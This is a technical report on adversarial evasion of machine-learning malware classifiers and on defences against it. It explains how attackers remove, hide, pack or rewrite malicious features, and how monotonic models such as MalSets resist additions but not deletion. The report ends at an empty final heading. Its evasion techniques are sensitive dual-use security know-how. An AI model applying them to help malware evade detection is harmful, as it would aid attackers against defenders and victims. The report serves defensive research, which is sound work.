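# Defending malware classifiers when attackers can remove or rewrite malicious parts

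## How malware classifiers read a file and what an attacker can change

Malware is software written to do harm, for instance to steal data, send expensive text messages from a victim's phone or lock files until the owner pays. A malware classifier, or detector, is a program that labels a file malicious or benign. Traditional antivirus products rely on signatures, rules that analysts write by hand to match a small family of malicious files. These rules usually miss new malware, even when it does the same thing as the old. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) puts the number of new samples at millions per day. Researchers therefore use machine learning to train classifiers on labelled files, and hope that they generalise to files nobody has analysed yet.

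Malware authors respond by altering their files until the classifier labels them benign, which is called evasion. In the simplest version, the additive attack, they add harmless-looking content and leave everything else in place. Monotonic classifiers resist this attack by construction because their malware score never falls when a feature appears or increases. This protection does not extend to attackers who also delete, hide or rewrite the incriminating parts, because those changes can lower the score by removing or reducing features that the classifier extracts from the file.

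### Reading a file and running it

Static analysis examines a file without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the file and records what it does, such as the system functions it calls and the network addresses it contacts.

Static analysis can stop a malicious file before it runs, but Anderson and Roth (2018) note in *EMBER* that static detection is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure gives the right answer for every possible program. Dynamic analysis can catch malware when it misbehaves, but Raff and colleagues list several problems with it. Each sample needs a specially instrumented environment, usually a virtual machine, which takes a lot of computing. Some malware can detect that it is being analysed and change its behaviour. The test machine may also differ from the machines the malware targets, so the harmful behaviour may never appear. The three classifiers below are all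 static.

### Bytes, engineered features and strings

Windows programs use the Portable Executable (PE) format. A PE file starts with headers that describe it, followed by sections that hold code, data and resources such as icons. One of its tables lists the program's imported functions, which come from Windows or other libraries.

MalConv, the neural network that Raff and colleagues built, ignores this structure and reads the raw bytes, up to about two million of them. As *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018) describes, it pads shorter files and cuts off longer ones at the limit. The network first replaces each byte, a value from 0 to 255, with a short list of learned numbers. It does this because bytes with close values, such as 65 and 66, don't necessarily have similar meanings, and the same value can be part of a word, an instruction or a picture. Next, 128 filters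 process the file in consecutive windows of 500 bytes, and the network keeps only each filter's strongest response in the file. The final layers turn those responses into a score. Raff and colleagues chose to keep the maximum regardless of position because a programmer can rearrange the contents of a PE file in almost any order without changing what it does, as long as the internal pointers still lead to the right places. Later raw-byte detectors have moved from convolutional networks such as MalConv towards transformers, the architecture behind language models, according to *Bytes to Threats* (2026).

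EMBER, by contrast, uses features that experts chose by hand. It is a public dataset with a fixed feature extractor, the procedure that turns a file into its features. Five of the eight feature groups come from parsing the PE format: general file information, header fields, imported functions, exported functions and section properties. The other three, which need no parsing, are a count of each byte value, a histogram that pairs byte values with the randomness of the bytes around them, and statistics about readable text. Function and library names are unlimited in number, so the extractor hashes each name into one of a fixed number of slots. The 2018 version produced 2,351 numbers per file, and Anderson and Roth trained a set of decision trees on them. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) introduced the current version, which produces 2,568 numbers, including 88 for parsing errors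 and warnings.

A classifier outputs a score, and its operator chooses the threshold above which a file counts as malware. A lower threshold catches more malware but also mislabels more benign files, so classifiers have to be compared at the same false positive rate, the share of benign files labeled malicious. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, Anderson and Roth measured detection rates of about 93% for the EMBER trees and 92.2% for MalConv; at 1%, they were 98.2% and 97.3%. They call the dataset relatively easy because more than 40 antivirus vendors had already flagged each malicious file in it. Joyce and colleagues therefore added a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on the scanning service VirusTotal initially detected.

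Classifiers that score the same on familiar data can also perform very differently on newer programs. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained both classifiers on the same files, and each had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed malware and false alarms, where 1 is best) of 0.99. On programs dated between 2019 and 2022, several years newer than the training data, the EMBER model averaged 0.78 and MalConv 0.52.

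The third input comes from Android apps, which are compressed archives containing code and a manifest, a file that declares, among other things, which permissions the app requests. The classifier Drebin (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) extracts eight sets of strings from each app. Four come from the manifest: hardware components, requested permissions, names of app components, and the system messages to which the app responds. The other four come from the code: calls to restricted functions, permissions the app actually uses, calls to functions common in malware, and network addresses. The paper's data contained roughly 545,000 different strings. Each app is represented as a list of ones and zeros, with a one for every string it contains.

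Training gives each string $s$ a weight $w_s$, and the score of an app $x$ is just the sum of the weights of its strings:

$$f(x) = \sum_{s \in x} w_s$$

If the sum exceeds a threshold $t$, Drebin labels the app malicious. Arp and colleagues report that the system detected 94% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. They consider that rate acceptable because the average American smartphone held only 41 apps in 2012. That is still about two false alarms for every five phones.

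### Why a changed feature list may match no program

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account of how files and features relate. The problem space is the set of real objects, which here are working files. The feature space is the set of numerical descriptions computed from them. A feature extractor $\varphi$ maps a file $z$ to its description $x = \varphi(z)$.

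An attacker who works in feature space looks for a change $\delta$ such that the classifier labels $x + \delta$ benign. This is often easy, but the attacker still needs a working file whose features are $x + \delta$. The feature mapping $\varphi$ cannot simply be inverted to produce one, because many files can share the same feature vector and some vectors match no file. Li, Li and colleagues (2020) give a simple example in *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*. Android requires an app to declare the permissions it uses. Changing a permission's value from one to zero in a Drebin vector is easy, but deleting the declaration from the app's manifest causes an error when the app runs.

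Features are also entangled. Adding one imported function to a Windows program alters EMBER's import count and hashed names, and probably its text statistics and byte counts too. Pierazzi and colleagues use the term side-effect features, written $\eta$, for changes that the attacker did not seek but had to accept to keep the file valid. The altered file $z'$ then has the description

$$\varphi(z') = x + \delta + \eta$$

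and $\eta$ can move the score in either direction. In their survey of Android attacks, Berger, Dvir and Hajaj (2022), in *Problem-Space Evasion Attacks in the Android OS*, conclude that results obtained purely in feature space are poor stand-ins for attacks on real apps.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a successful attack with a real file requires a successful attack in feature space. So if a defender can show that no feature change within some limits changes the classifier's label, then no file whose features stay within those limits can change it either. This guarantee covers everything an attacker can do only if the limits include every feature change the attacker can make.

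Pierazzi and colleagues set out four constraints on the attacker. The first is the set of available transformations, meaning the edits the attacker can make automatically, for example additions only. The second is preserved semantics, which means the altered program must still do what the attacker wants. Changes that meet this constraint are called functionality-preserving. No general method can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so the definition relies on a suite of tests that both versions must pass. In practice, the designers of many of the attacks surveyed by Berger and colleagues ran no functional test. The survey separates these attacks from those whose designers installed and started the app, and from those whose designers also exercised its commands.

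The third constraint is plausibility, which means the file must look like a normal program to an analyst who inspects it. Checking this usually takes human judgement. The fourth is robustness to preprocessing, which means the change must survive any cleaning the defender does before classification. An attack that only adds unused permission requests to a manifest does not meet this constraint, because a defender can find and discard permissions that the code never uses.

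### Adding, removing and rewriting

The developer of a harmless calculator app can change the features a classifier reads by adding, removing or rewriting parts of the app. Adding a page of help text keeps every old feature and may create new ones. Removing an unused camera permission deletes one string from the manifest. Rewriting a loop as another kind that computes the same result may remove some features and put others in their place. Pierazzi and colleagues describe modification as a combination of addition and removal, and count obfuscation, which makes code hard to read, as a special case of modification.

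The same edit can affect one classifier and not another. The new loop changes MalConv's input bytes and EMBER's byte counts, but it changes none of Drebin's strings. Arp and colleagues write that reordering code or inserting junk code does not affect Drebin, whereas renaming an app's components may weaken features it depends on.

An attacker can therefore remove a feature and keep the behaviour behind it, because a static extractor records only traces of behaviour. GoldDream, a family of Android malware in the Drebin data, collects information from phones and sends it to an outside server. The hostname of that server has a weight of 0.93, the second highest for the family, after a text-message function at 1.07. If the operators move to a new server, the old hostname disappears from the app and its weight drops out of the sum, but the app keeps stealing data. A feature can also remain after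 the behaviour is gone. An app can keep requesting a permission after its developer has deleted the code that used it, which is one reason to record requested and used permissions separately.

A static extractor also cannot recover the strings in code that an app decrypts or loads only at run time. Drebin records the function calls that commonly accompany such code, so its features can indicate that code is hidden but not what it contains. In this report, removal covers all of these cases, because the extractor no longer outputs a feature that counted towards a malicious verdict, whether or not the behaviour is gone.

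### What the attacker knows and how researchers count success

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, wants and can change. A white-box attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its training data, features, learning algorithm and learned weights. A black-box attacker can only submit files and observe the scores or labels returned, but usually has a general idea of the kind of features the classifier uses. Other attackers have partial knowledge, such as those who know the features and train a substitute classifier on their own data. Pierazzi and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, following the old cryptographic principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

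The attack success rate is the share of originally detected malware that the classifier labels benign after the attack. Pierazzi and colleagues had 5,952 malicious apps in their test set, of which Drebin originally detected 5,330. The other 622 don't count towards the rate, because they evaded detection without an attack. Using additions alone, Pierazzi and colleagues reached a success rate of 100%, but this figure leaves out the apps on which their editing software crashed, between about 10% and 27% depending on the setting. They attribute the crashes to bugs in a research tool rather than to any limit of the attack, which seems fair, but the 100% still covers only the apps they managed to build. The success rate also depends on the detection threshold. A stricter limit on false alarms raises the threshold, so the attacker doesn't have to lower an app's score as much to evade detection.

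### Why "small" changes are the wrong measure

Much of the research on fooling classifiers began with images, where the attacker may alter every pixel, but only so slightly that a person notices nothing. Researchers enforce this by limiting the size of the change $\delta$, and they use that limit as a proxy for the requirement that the picture still shows the same thing.

For malware, the size of a change is a poor guide to whether an attacker can make it. One wrong byte in a header may stop the program from loading, yet a very large change can be acceptable because the victim never looks at the bytes and the file only has to keep working. Some of the attacks that Ponte and colleagues use in their benchmark inject megabytes. There is also no obvious way to measure the size of a change, because bytes are categories with no defined distance between them, as *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020) points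 out.

A defence can fail even if it forces attackers to change more features. Sec-SVM, a hardened version of Drebin, spreads the weights more evenly over the features so that an attacker has to change more of them. Pierazzi and colleagues confirmed that evading it took more feature changes, but their attack still succeeded on every app they managed to build, usually with less than 100 seconds of code editing per app.

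## Why protection against added content does not extend to removal

Sec-SVM forced attackers to add more features to evade detection, but they could still succeed by adding enough. A monotonic classifier prevents this because adding features never lowers a file's maliciousness score, so a detected file stays detected however much is added. It follows that removing features never raises the score and can lower it, which is why attackers gain from removal.

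### The proof, with a toy score

Drebin's score is a sum of string weights. Strings that are common in benign apps tend to get negative weights, so an attacker can lower the score by adding them. The simplest monotonic classifier uses the same sum but doesn't allow negative weights.

Suppose a classifier flags every file that scores 4 or more, and a file contains three indicators of malware with weights of 3, 1 and 1, for a total score of 5. Without the restriction, the classifier might give help text a weight of −2, and the attacker could avoid detection by adding a page of it to lower the score to 3. Under the restriction, help text can't have a negative weight, so adding it leaves the score at 5 or higher.

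To see that this holds for every addition, let $S$ be the set of features in the file and $A$ any set of new ones. Then

$$f(S \cup A) = f(S) + \sum_{s \in A} w_s \ge f(S)$$

because a sum of non-negative numbers cannot be negative. The argument puts no limit on the size of $A$, and it holds even if the attacker knows every weight.

Now let the attacker take away a set $R$ of existing features instead:

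$$f(S \setminus R) = f(S) - \sum_{s \in R} w_s \le f(S)$$

So removing a feature either lowers the score, which helps the attacker, or leaves it unchanged. In the toy example, removing the first indicator leaves a score of 2, and the file passes. Removing either of the smaller ones leaves 4, which the classifier still flags. The file passes only if the lost weight is greater than the margin, the distance between the score and the threshold, which here is 1. Monotonicity does not prevent a single feature's weight from exceeding the margin. Capping the weights can, but that is a separate defence.

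### Conditions for the guarantee

In general, a classifier $f$ is monotonic if $f(x) \le f(x')$ whenever every feature in $x'$ is at least as large as the same feature in $x$. A neural network meets this condition if all its weights are non-negative and the function applied after each layer never decreases, since raising an input then cannot lower any later value. For decision trees, the training software can rule out splits that would make the score fall as a feature rises.

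The feature extractor matters as well, because the attacker adds content to a file and not directly to a list of features. For the features to be monotonic, adding content must never lower them. If a feature is the share of bytes that have a particular value, adding other bytes lowers it. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, note that histograms typically fail this requirement. They also prove that every robust detector is monotonic in some representation of its features, but the proof doesn't show how to find that representation.

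### The assumption that removal is hard

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) introduced monotonicity as a security property for malware classifiers. They knew that it did not protect against attackers removing content, and tried to address removal through their choice of features.

They started from yes-or-no features that described Windows programs, some of which came from running the programs in a test environment. They dropped the kinds of features that an attacker could easily change in both directions, such as the network addresses a program contacts and the metadata in its header, and kept those that were easy to switch on but hard to switch off. Anyone can strip a trusted company's digital signature from a program, but few malware authors can obtain one, so they set that feature to one when the signature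 is missing. This left 8 of the 13 categories and about 100,000 of the 200,000 features.

The guarantee against a realistic attacker depends on the remaining features being hard to switch off, which Incer and colleagues argued but did not test. Their argument is stronger for some features than for others. Ransomware can hardly avoid file operations, because it has to read and write most of the files on a disk. For imported functions, they said only that finding another way to get the same functionality is likely possible but might not be trivial.

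Incer and colleagues did protect against two easy rewrites. A program can load a library when it starts or request it while running, and an attacker can swap one method for the other, so they merged the two into a single feature. They also replaced the separate features for individual packers with one that records whether the program uses any packer, so switching packers doesn't change it. Leaving the program unpacked would turn the feature off, but the researchers assume that attackers who pack their files have a reason to keep doing so.

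The dataset had over 1.1 million programs, which VirusTotal had analysed between 2011 and 2014. Incer and colleagues trained on scans from before a given date and tested on the 40,000 scans that followed, and repeated this for five dates. On average, the monotonic classifier detected 61.9% of malware at a false positive rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary classifier detected 74.6% at 0.9%. The difference, which they call the "cost of security", averaged about 13 percentage points and ranged from about 8 to nearly 20 depending on the date. Because the monotonic classifier used only half the features and the ordinary one used all of them, the difference reflects both the missing features and the monotonic constraint.

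The defender can avoid much of the loss by running both classifiers and flagging a file when either one does. One such combination detected 73% of malware at a 1% false positive rate. The monotonic classifier caught 56% of the malware, and no additions could hide those files. The ordinary classifier caught the other 17%, which an attacker could still hide.

### Neural networks and an accidental removal

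Two papers applied the same constraint to neural networks in 2018. In *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, Kouzemtchenko (2018) trained a network on the Drebin data and allowed no negative weights. An attack that added entries to the app's manifest never succeeded. The network missed 6.29% of malware and raised false alarms on 0.75% of benign apps. Kouzemtchenko also tried penalising negative weights instead of forbidding them, hoping to recover some accuracy, but the best network trained that way did worse on every measure.

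Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, applied the constraint to MalConv and to a simpler classifier that checks a file for particular six-byte sequences. After each training step, they set any negative weight to zero. An attacker who could append an unused section of any size to a malicious program evaded the ordinary MalConv with 95.4% of files and the constrained version with 0.6%. Adding the 41 most benign-looking sequences let every malicious file evade the ordinary version of the simpler classifier, but none evaded the constrained version.

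The constraint again reduced the share of malware detected, from 97.2% to 88.8% for MalConv and from 98.7% to 88.5% for the simpler classifier. Fleshman and colleagues consider this loss reasonable because the unconstrained models fail almost completely under attack.

The 0.6% should have been zero, but MalConv had learned to treat the padding it adds to short files as a slight sign of malware, because malicious files in the training data were smaller on average than benign ones. An appended section replaced some of that padding, so the network's input lost something that counted as malicious even though the attacker had only added to the file. Random bytes worked just as well as carefully chosen ones. Fleshman and colleagues propose a simple fix, forcing the padding value to contribute nothing.

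Even with that fix, the proof does not cover every addition to a file. Inserting content between functions can shift every later byte relative to MalConv's 500-byte windows, and a filter's old strongest response may then disappear. Adding to the file can therefore reduce the feature values that the classifier uses. Fleshman and colleagues nevertheless expect the defence to hold against such insertions. Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili (2022), in *MAL2GCN*, report that other studies found the non-negative MalConv still vulnerable to appended content.

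Fleshman and colleagues state that, under their defence, an attacker must rewrite the program or do something comparably difficult, such as packing it. They suggest dynamic analysis to counter packing, but their experiments cover neither. Their argument for the defence is that it makes attackers work harder. Adding content is easy and currently works, so attackers have little reason to try anything more difficult until a defence takes that option away.

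### Deployment at Microsoft

Microsoft added its first monotonic models to its antivirus service in late 2018, citing the work of Incer and colleagues. In a 2019 post, *New machine learning model sifts through the good to unearth the bad in evasive malware*, the company reports that these models detect less malware overall than its ordinary ones but catch some attacks that the ordinary ones miss, so it runs both. By then it had three monotonic models in use, and one of them blocked malware that nothing else caught on an average of 200,000 devices a month.

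One of Microsoft's examples is LockerGoga, a ransomware family that carried valid digital signatures. An ordinary model may count a signature as evidence that a file is benign, whereas a monotonic model ignores it. This is good evidence that real attackers add benign features and that the defence helps against them. But the figure of 200,000 devices does not show how well the defence handles removal, and Microsoft writes that an attacker would have to remove malicious features to evade such a model.

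Microsoft combines its models in a stacked ensemble, in which another classifier learns to weigh their outputs. The guarantee for one monotonic model holds for the final verdict only if the other models cannot override it. Incer and colleagues used a simpler rule that always preserves the guarantee, flagging a file whenever either classifier does.

### What deletion did to monotonic PDF classifiers

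Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, tested whether monotonic classifiers still detect malicious documents after parts are deleted. A PDF document is a tree of objects, and they trained monotonic decision trees on features that recorded which paths through the tree were present. They then deleted each top-level branch of a malicious document in turn, and counted the documents that the classifier still flagged after every deletion.

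| Change to the document | Monotonic trees | Ordinary neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Any insertions at all | about 99% | 0% |
| Deletion within one branch | 6–9% | 90% |
| Deletion within two branches | 0% | 50% |

Each percentage is the share of malicious test documents for which the researchers could verify that no change of the given kind would produce a benign verdict. The monotonic trees did far worse than the undefended network on deletion. The constraint may not explain the whole gap, because the two are different types of model, but it plausibly contributes. A monotonic classifier has to rely entirely on what is present, while an ordinary classifier can also count the absence of typical benign content as evidence of malware, which deletion does not undo.

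These numbers make deletion look easier than it is, since a deletion may also remove the malicious part. In a separate test, an attack with full knowledge of the monotonic classifiers found benign-looking features for each of the 3,416 malicious test documents, with at most 15 changes per document. But when Chen and colleagues turned those features back into PDFs, none was still malicious, because the attack had deleted the exploit, the part that takes advantage of a flaw in the PDF reader.

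They then tried an attack designed for this defence, which combined deletion with moving the exploit to a different place in the document. They used a test environment to check that the malicious behaviour survived. The monotonic classifier's detection rate fell to zero within ten feature changes. Incer and colleagues had hoped that removal would be hard enough to deter attackers, but this did not hold, at least for PDFs.

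Chen and colleagues also tested an attack that inserts the malicious content of one document into a benign one. The monotonic classifier caught 48.8% of 250 such files. Its guarantee covers additions to a file it already flags, but here the attacker adds to a benign document. Compared with the original malicious document, the new one has lost everything except the part the attacker carried over.

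### MalSets and the price of monotonicity

Later work on monotonic classifiers has mostly tried to reduce the loss in detection. A recent attempt is MalSets, an Android classifier introduced in *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026).

Herzog and colleagues trace the loss to two causes. First, benign features cannot lower a file's score. If a benign app contains every feature of a malicious one, any monotonic classifier must score the benign app at least as high. Second, classifiers built on Drebin's strings usually work from a fixed list of about 10,000 strings chosen during training and ignore all others. In their dataset, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period never occurred in the training year. A short list makes the first problem worse, because apps that differ only in unlisted strings look identical to the classifier. They estimate that the overlap with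 benign apps affects 32% of malware under the fixed list and 3% when the classifier can use every string.

To compute a score, MalSets first uses a general-purpose text encoder to convert each string $s$ into 3,072 numbers, written $e(s)$. The encoder accepts any text, so it can handle new strings. A small trained network $\phi$ then reduces $e(s)$ to 200 non-negative numbers, called channels.

The second step is max pooling. For each channel $j$, MalSets keeps only the largest value that any string in the app produces:

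$$r_j(S) = \max_{s \in S} \phi_j(e(s))$$

Herzog and colleagues call the string that produces this largest value the channel's witness. In the third step, a monotone head (a final layer with no negative weights) adds up the channels:

$$f(S) = b + \sum_j w_j\, r_j(S), \qquad w_j \ge 0$$

Here $b$ is a constant. When an attacker adds a set of strings $A$, each channel becomes the larger of $r_j(S)$ and $r_j(A)$, so no channel can fall. Since no weight is negative, the score cannot fall either:

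$$f(S \cup A) \ge f(S)$$

This design restricts the network less because only the final layer needs non-negative weights to guarantee protection. The network $\phi$ can use negative weights because it processes each string separately, so added content cannot change its output for a string already in the app. A conventional network that adds its inputs together needs non-negative weights in every layer. When Herzog and colleagues constrained only the last layer of such a network, DeepDrebin, the strongest attack still evaded it every time.

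The researchers tested MalSets on Hypercube, a set of 224,965 apps from the Google Play store. Each detector was trained on apps from 2021 and then received 400 newly labelled apps a month. The reported results cover the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024. Five attacks inserted up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps into each malicious app. They ranged from choosing pieces at random to a white-box attack that always picked the most effective piece. The researchers applied each piece's precomputed effect to the app's features instead of building every altered app.

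| Detector | F1 without attack | F1 under white-box attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets | 38.4 | 38.4 | 0% |
| MalSets without the monotone head | 48.1 | 2.3 | 96.5% |
| Monotonic trees, after Incer and colleagues | 23.9 | 23.9 | 0% |
| Ordinary trees | 38.1 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepDrebin with no negative weights | 13.1 | 13.1 | 0% |
| Ordinary DeepDrebin | 37.5 | 0 | 100% |

None of the five attacks evaded MalSets, but the proof already implied that, so the drop in F1 is more informative. On a scale of 0 to 100, MalSets scores about 10 points lower than the same model without the monotone head. It still scores 14.5 points higher than the earlier monotonic trees, and slightly higher than ordinary DeepDrebin even when nobody is attacking. All the scores are low in absolute terms, and they come from a single app store.

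Whether it is worth giving up those 10 points also depends on what else the defender does. In another experiment, the attacked apps entered the monthly labelling and retraining. The version without the monotone head then reached an F1 of 36.7 under attack, close to MalSets at 38.4, although the attack still succeeded on 24.5% of the malware that version detected. When the attacker altered the apps further so that analysts were less likely to select them for labelling, its F1 fell to 30.3, while MalSets stayed at 38.4.

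This protection assumes that every original string stays in the app. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that removal and obfuscation are feasible but place both out of scope. They write that MalSets is robust to the removal of benign features, and that removing malware features without breaking the malicious behaviour is an open problem.

### What deleting a string does to the score

The MalSets formula shows what such a removal would do. The derivation below does not appear in *More Is Never Less*, and Herzog and colleagues did not test it.

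Suppose an attacker deletes one string $d$. If $d$ is not the witness for a channel, that channel keeps its value. If it is, the channel falls to the runner-up, the largest value among the remaining strings. The new score is therefore

$$f(S \setminus \{d\}) = f(S) - \sum_j w_j \left[ r_j(S) - r_j(S \setminus \{d\}) \right]$$

The bracket is the gap between the witness and the runner-up. It is zero where $d$ was not the witness and where another string tied with $d$. The app passes as benign if the weighted gaps add up to more than the margin.

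The toy score fits this formula. Suppose three strings each set a different channel, with values 3, 1 and 1, all other values are 0, all weights are 1 and $b$ is 0. The score is 5, and deleting the first string leaves 2, as in the simple sum. Now suppose the app also contains a similar fourth string that gives 2.5 in the first channel. The score is still 5, because only the maximum in each channel counts. But deleting the first string now leaves 4.5, because the fourth string then supplies the first channel's maximum, and the classifier still flags the app.

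The fourth string can back up the first only if the attacker leaves it in place. Deleting the fourth string alone does not change the score, and deleting the first alone lowers it by 0.5, but deleting both lowers it by 3. A defender who tests deletions one string at a time could therefore badly overestimate the detector's robustness.

The formula also qualifies the claim about benign features. Deleting a string does not lower the score if the string is not a witness, or if the runner-up is just as high. But even in a monotonic classifier, a string that is common in benign apps can still be the witness for a channel with a positive weight, and deleting it would then lower the score.

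Rewriting is a deletion followed by an addition. If new code replaces $d$ with another string $d'$, each affected channel takes the larger of the runner-up and the value that $d'$ produces. The replacement can only raise the score from its level after the deletion, by an amount that depends on how similarly the encoder and the network process the two strings. A renamed component might keep most of its value, while a new server address might keep very little. The size of these gaps in real apps has to be measured. MalSets has 200 channels and the median app in Hypercube has 199 strings, so the evidence could be spread across many strings or concentrated in a few.

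## How realistic removal and rewriting are

A defender can use the MalSets formula to calculate how much an app's score falls when a string disappears, but the formula doesn't show whether attackers can remove that string with an acceptable amount of effort. Attackers clearly can hide code and text inside their files, since malware authors routinely do so with tools that anyone can get. There is less evidence that they swap calls, restructure programs or rewrite them to fool a learned classifier, and most of it comes from laboratories.

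### What each kind of change requires

An attacker needs only the finished file to hide content. The most thorough method is packing, which stores the program compressed or encrypted and adds a small piece of code that restores it at run time. MalConv then receives scrambled bytes instead of the original code, and EMBER's extractor finds few of the original strings and often few of the imports. *Understanding Android Obfuscation Techniques* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a packed Android app as a wrapper and the encrypted original. Drebin therefore loses the function calls and network addresses in the original code, but it keeps most of what the manifest declares, because Android has to read the manifest. Packing also adds new features, such as very random bytes, the wrapper's own code and files typical of a particular packer. It is inexpensive, since packers are ordinary commercial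 products and several are free.

Malware authors can also hide a single part of a program. In one Windows family that Vitale, Aonzo and colleagues examined for *The Polymorphism Maze*, the malicious code was encoded inside an image. Descriptive data is even easier to remove. In *Burning the Adversarial Bridges*, Abusnaina, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out that header fields such as the creation date don't affect how a program works, so an attacker can erase the evidence a classifier takes from them with almost no effort.

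Swapping a call for an equivalent takes more knowledge. The attacker must find an equivalent that accepts the same inputs and edit compiled code without introducing errors. A calculator app, for example, can save its history through different library functions, and an extractor records the name of the one it uses. The app can also look up a function by name while it runs, a technique called reflection. The extractor then finds the general lookup functions but may not find the target. Dong and colleagues tried to recover these targets by tracing the names backwards through the code. They succeeded for 65.7% of lookups in Google Play apps and 27.1% in malware, where most of the names came out of decryption routines. Reflection was about as common in benign apps as in malware, so its presence alone is little evidence that an app is malicious.

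Restructuring keeps a file's parts but changes their names or arrangement. An attacker can move the exploit within a PDF, which defeated the monotonic classifier of Chen and colleagues, or rename an app's components. New names, paths and positions replace the old ones, while the calls to the operating system stay. The difficulty is that every reference to a moved or renamed part must change too. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) found that one earlier Android attack left references to components under their old names, and the apps crashed when they reached them. Finished Windows programs are harder to change without breaking them. Abusnaina and colleagues write that removing content from one may leave it unable to run.

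Rewriting from source code gives the attacker the most freedom. Bytes, text, library functions and file layout can all change at once, and the new features depend on the language and compiler. Sometimes the program changes without any rewriting. Vitale and colleagues cite earlier work in which compiling identical source with slightly different settings changed anywhere from almost none to most of the program. The program must still make the operating system requests it needs to do its job. However, the attacker needs the source and has to recompile it and distribute the new version. Abusnaina and colleagues describe this work as mostly manual for Windows malware, but make an exception for Android, where an attacker can recover editable code from the finished app and rebuild it.

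### How common obfuscation is in Android apps

Dong and colleagues collected 114,560 apps in 2016 and 2017: 26,614 from Google Play, 65,666 from six Chinese app stores and 22,280 malicious ones. They found that meaningless names had replaced the programmer's names for classes and functions in 63.5% of the malware, slightly below the share in the Chinese stores. They attribute the malware without renaming partly to inexperienced authors and partly to harmless apps that antivirus products had flagged because of an advertising library. Encrypted text looked like a better sign of malice, because it was almost absent from benign apps and more common in malware.

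Obfuscation has since become normal in legitimate software. *An Empirical Study of Code Obfuscation Practices in the Google Play Store* (Niroshan, Seneviratne and Seneviratne, 2025) analysed 548,967 apps last updated between 2016 and 2023. Its classifier labelled 56% of them obfuscated overall and about 66% for 2023. Among the 1,000 most popular apps, the share was about 93%. Treating obfuscation as proof of malice would therefore block most of these apps.

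These figures overstate how much evidence disappears, because nearly all the obfuscated apps used renaming, which removes little. Renaming changes the programmer's own names but usually leaves calls to Android's built-in functions readable, and Drebin depends heavily on those calls. Encrypting text removes more, but the two studies disagree about how common it is. Niroshan and colleagues' figures for apps from 2016 to 2018 imply that about a third of all apps encrypted their text, whereas Dong and colleagues found encrypted text in almost no benign apps. Because the apps in both studies date from roughly the same years, a change in developers' habits can't explain the difference.

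The newer study's detectors may be part of the explanation. Niroshan and colleagues attribute 41% of the obfuscated apps to ProGuard, a free tool that doesn't encrypt text or scramble the order in which code runs (control-flow obfuscation). So at most 59% should show either technique, yet they count 63% with encrypted text and 81% with altered control flow. Some apps may contain libraries whose makers had already obfuscated them, and some labels are probably wrong. The classifiers that identify techniques were right about 80% of the time on apps obfuscated with a tool absent from the training data. It is therefore uncertain how well encrypted text ever separated malware from benign apps, and whether it still does.

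### How common packing is

Four recent studies measured packing on Windows, macOS and Android. Vitale and colleagues analysed 66,160 malicious Windows files from 743 families, mostly submitted to VirusTotal between August 2021 and March 2022. *ViPER* (2026) uses 200,000 Windows files, half malicious and half benign. Attigah and Igbe (2026) gathered 44,804 malicious macOS programs for *MALET & Katalina*. For *To Unpack or Not to Unpack*, Asghari and Zhao (2025) downloaded 12,341 Android apps between June and August 2024 from two stores, one serving China and the other users elsewhere.

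| Study | Platform | Malware packed | Benign or store apps packed | How the researchers identified packing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitale and colleagues | Windows | 24–37% | not measured | signatures of known packers |
| Vitale and colleagues | Windows | 84% | not measured | learned classifier |
| *ViPER* | Windows | 76% | 73% | rules about file structure |
| Attigah and Igbe | macOS | 1.36% | not given here | known packers only |
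| Asghari and Zhao | Android, Chinese store | not measured | 58.8% | either of two identification tools |
| Asghari and Zhao | Android, other store | not measured | 2% | either of two identification tools |

The two results from Vitale and colleagues cover the same files and differ only because of the method. Signatures miss packers that malware authors wrote themselves, and the classifier may count files that are not packed, so Vitale and colleagues treat the signature result as a lower bound and the classifier result as an upper bound. Even at the lower bound, roughly a quarter of this malware hid its code with a packer that a signature could recognise.

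The *ViPER* percentages describe a dataset built for training, not how common packing is among files in circulation. They also conflict with a claim in *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) that real-world malware datasets contain substantially more packed malicious files than packed benign ones. A classifier trained on such datasets can learn to treat packing itself as a sign of malware and neglect what the program does, whereas in data like *ViPER*'s, packing barely helps distinguish malware from benign files. The suspicion a packed file deserves therefore depends on which files a defender sees.

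The macOS figure shows that attackers don't always need packing, but it can miss some packed malware. Attigah and Igbe counted only widely available packers, and the only one they found was UPX, a free program. Their VirusTotal search also returned only files that at least five antivirus engines had flagged, so it would miss malware that packing had hidden from enough engines. Any collection of known malware has some version of this problem.

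A high rate of packing doesn't show that packing defeats classifiers, or that malware authors intended it to. Many only need each copy to differ from the files on a list of known files. Vitale and colleagues divided every file into 12 parts and found that 454 of the 743 families had no part in common across most of their samples. A single changed byte was enough for a part to count as different, so this result doesn't show that the files were extensively rewritten. Packing doesn't account for the variety, since the packing classifier labelled 84.7% of files in those families as packed, against 83.6% in the rest.

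They then compared code more loosely, function by function, in the 637 families whose main code section had failed stricter comparisons. Only seven of those families had similar code. The looser comparison still can't distinguish rewriting from packing, because in a packed file it covers the unpacking code and the scrambled contents instead of the original program.

### What deliberate changes achieve

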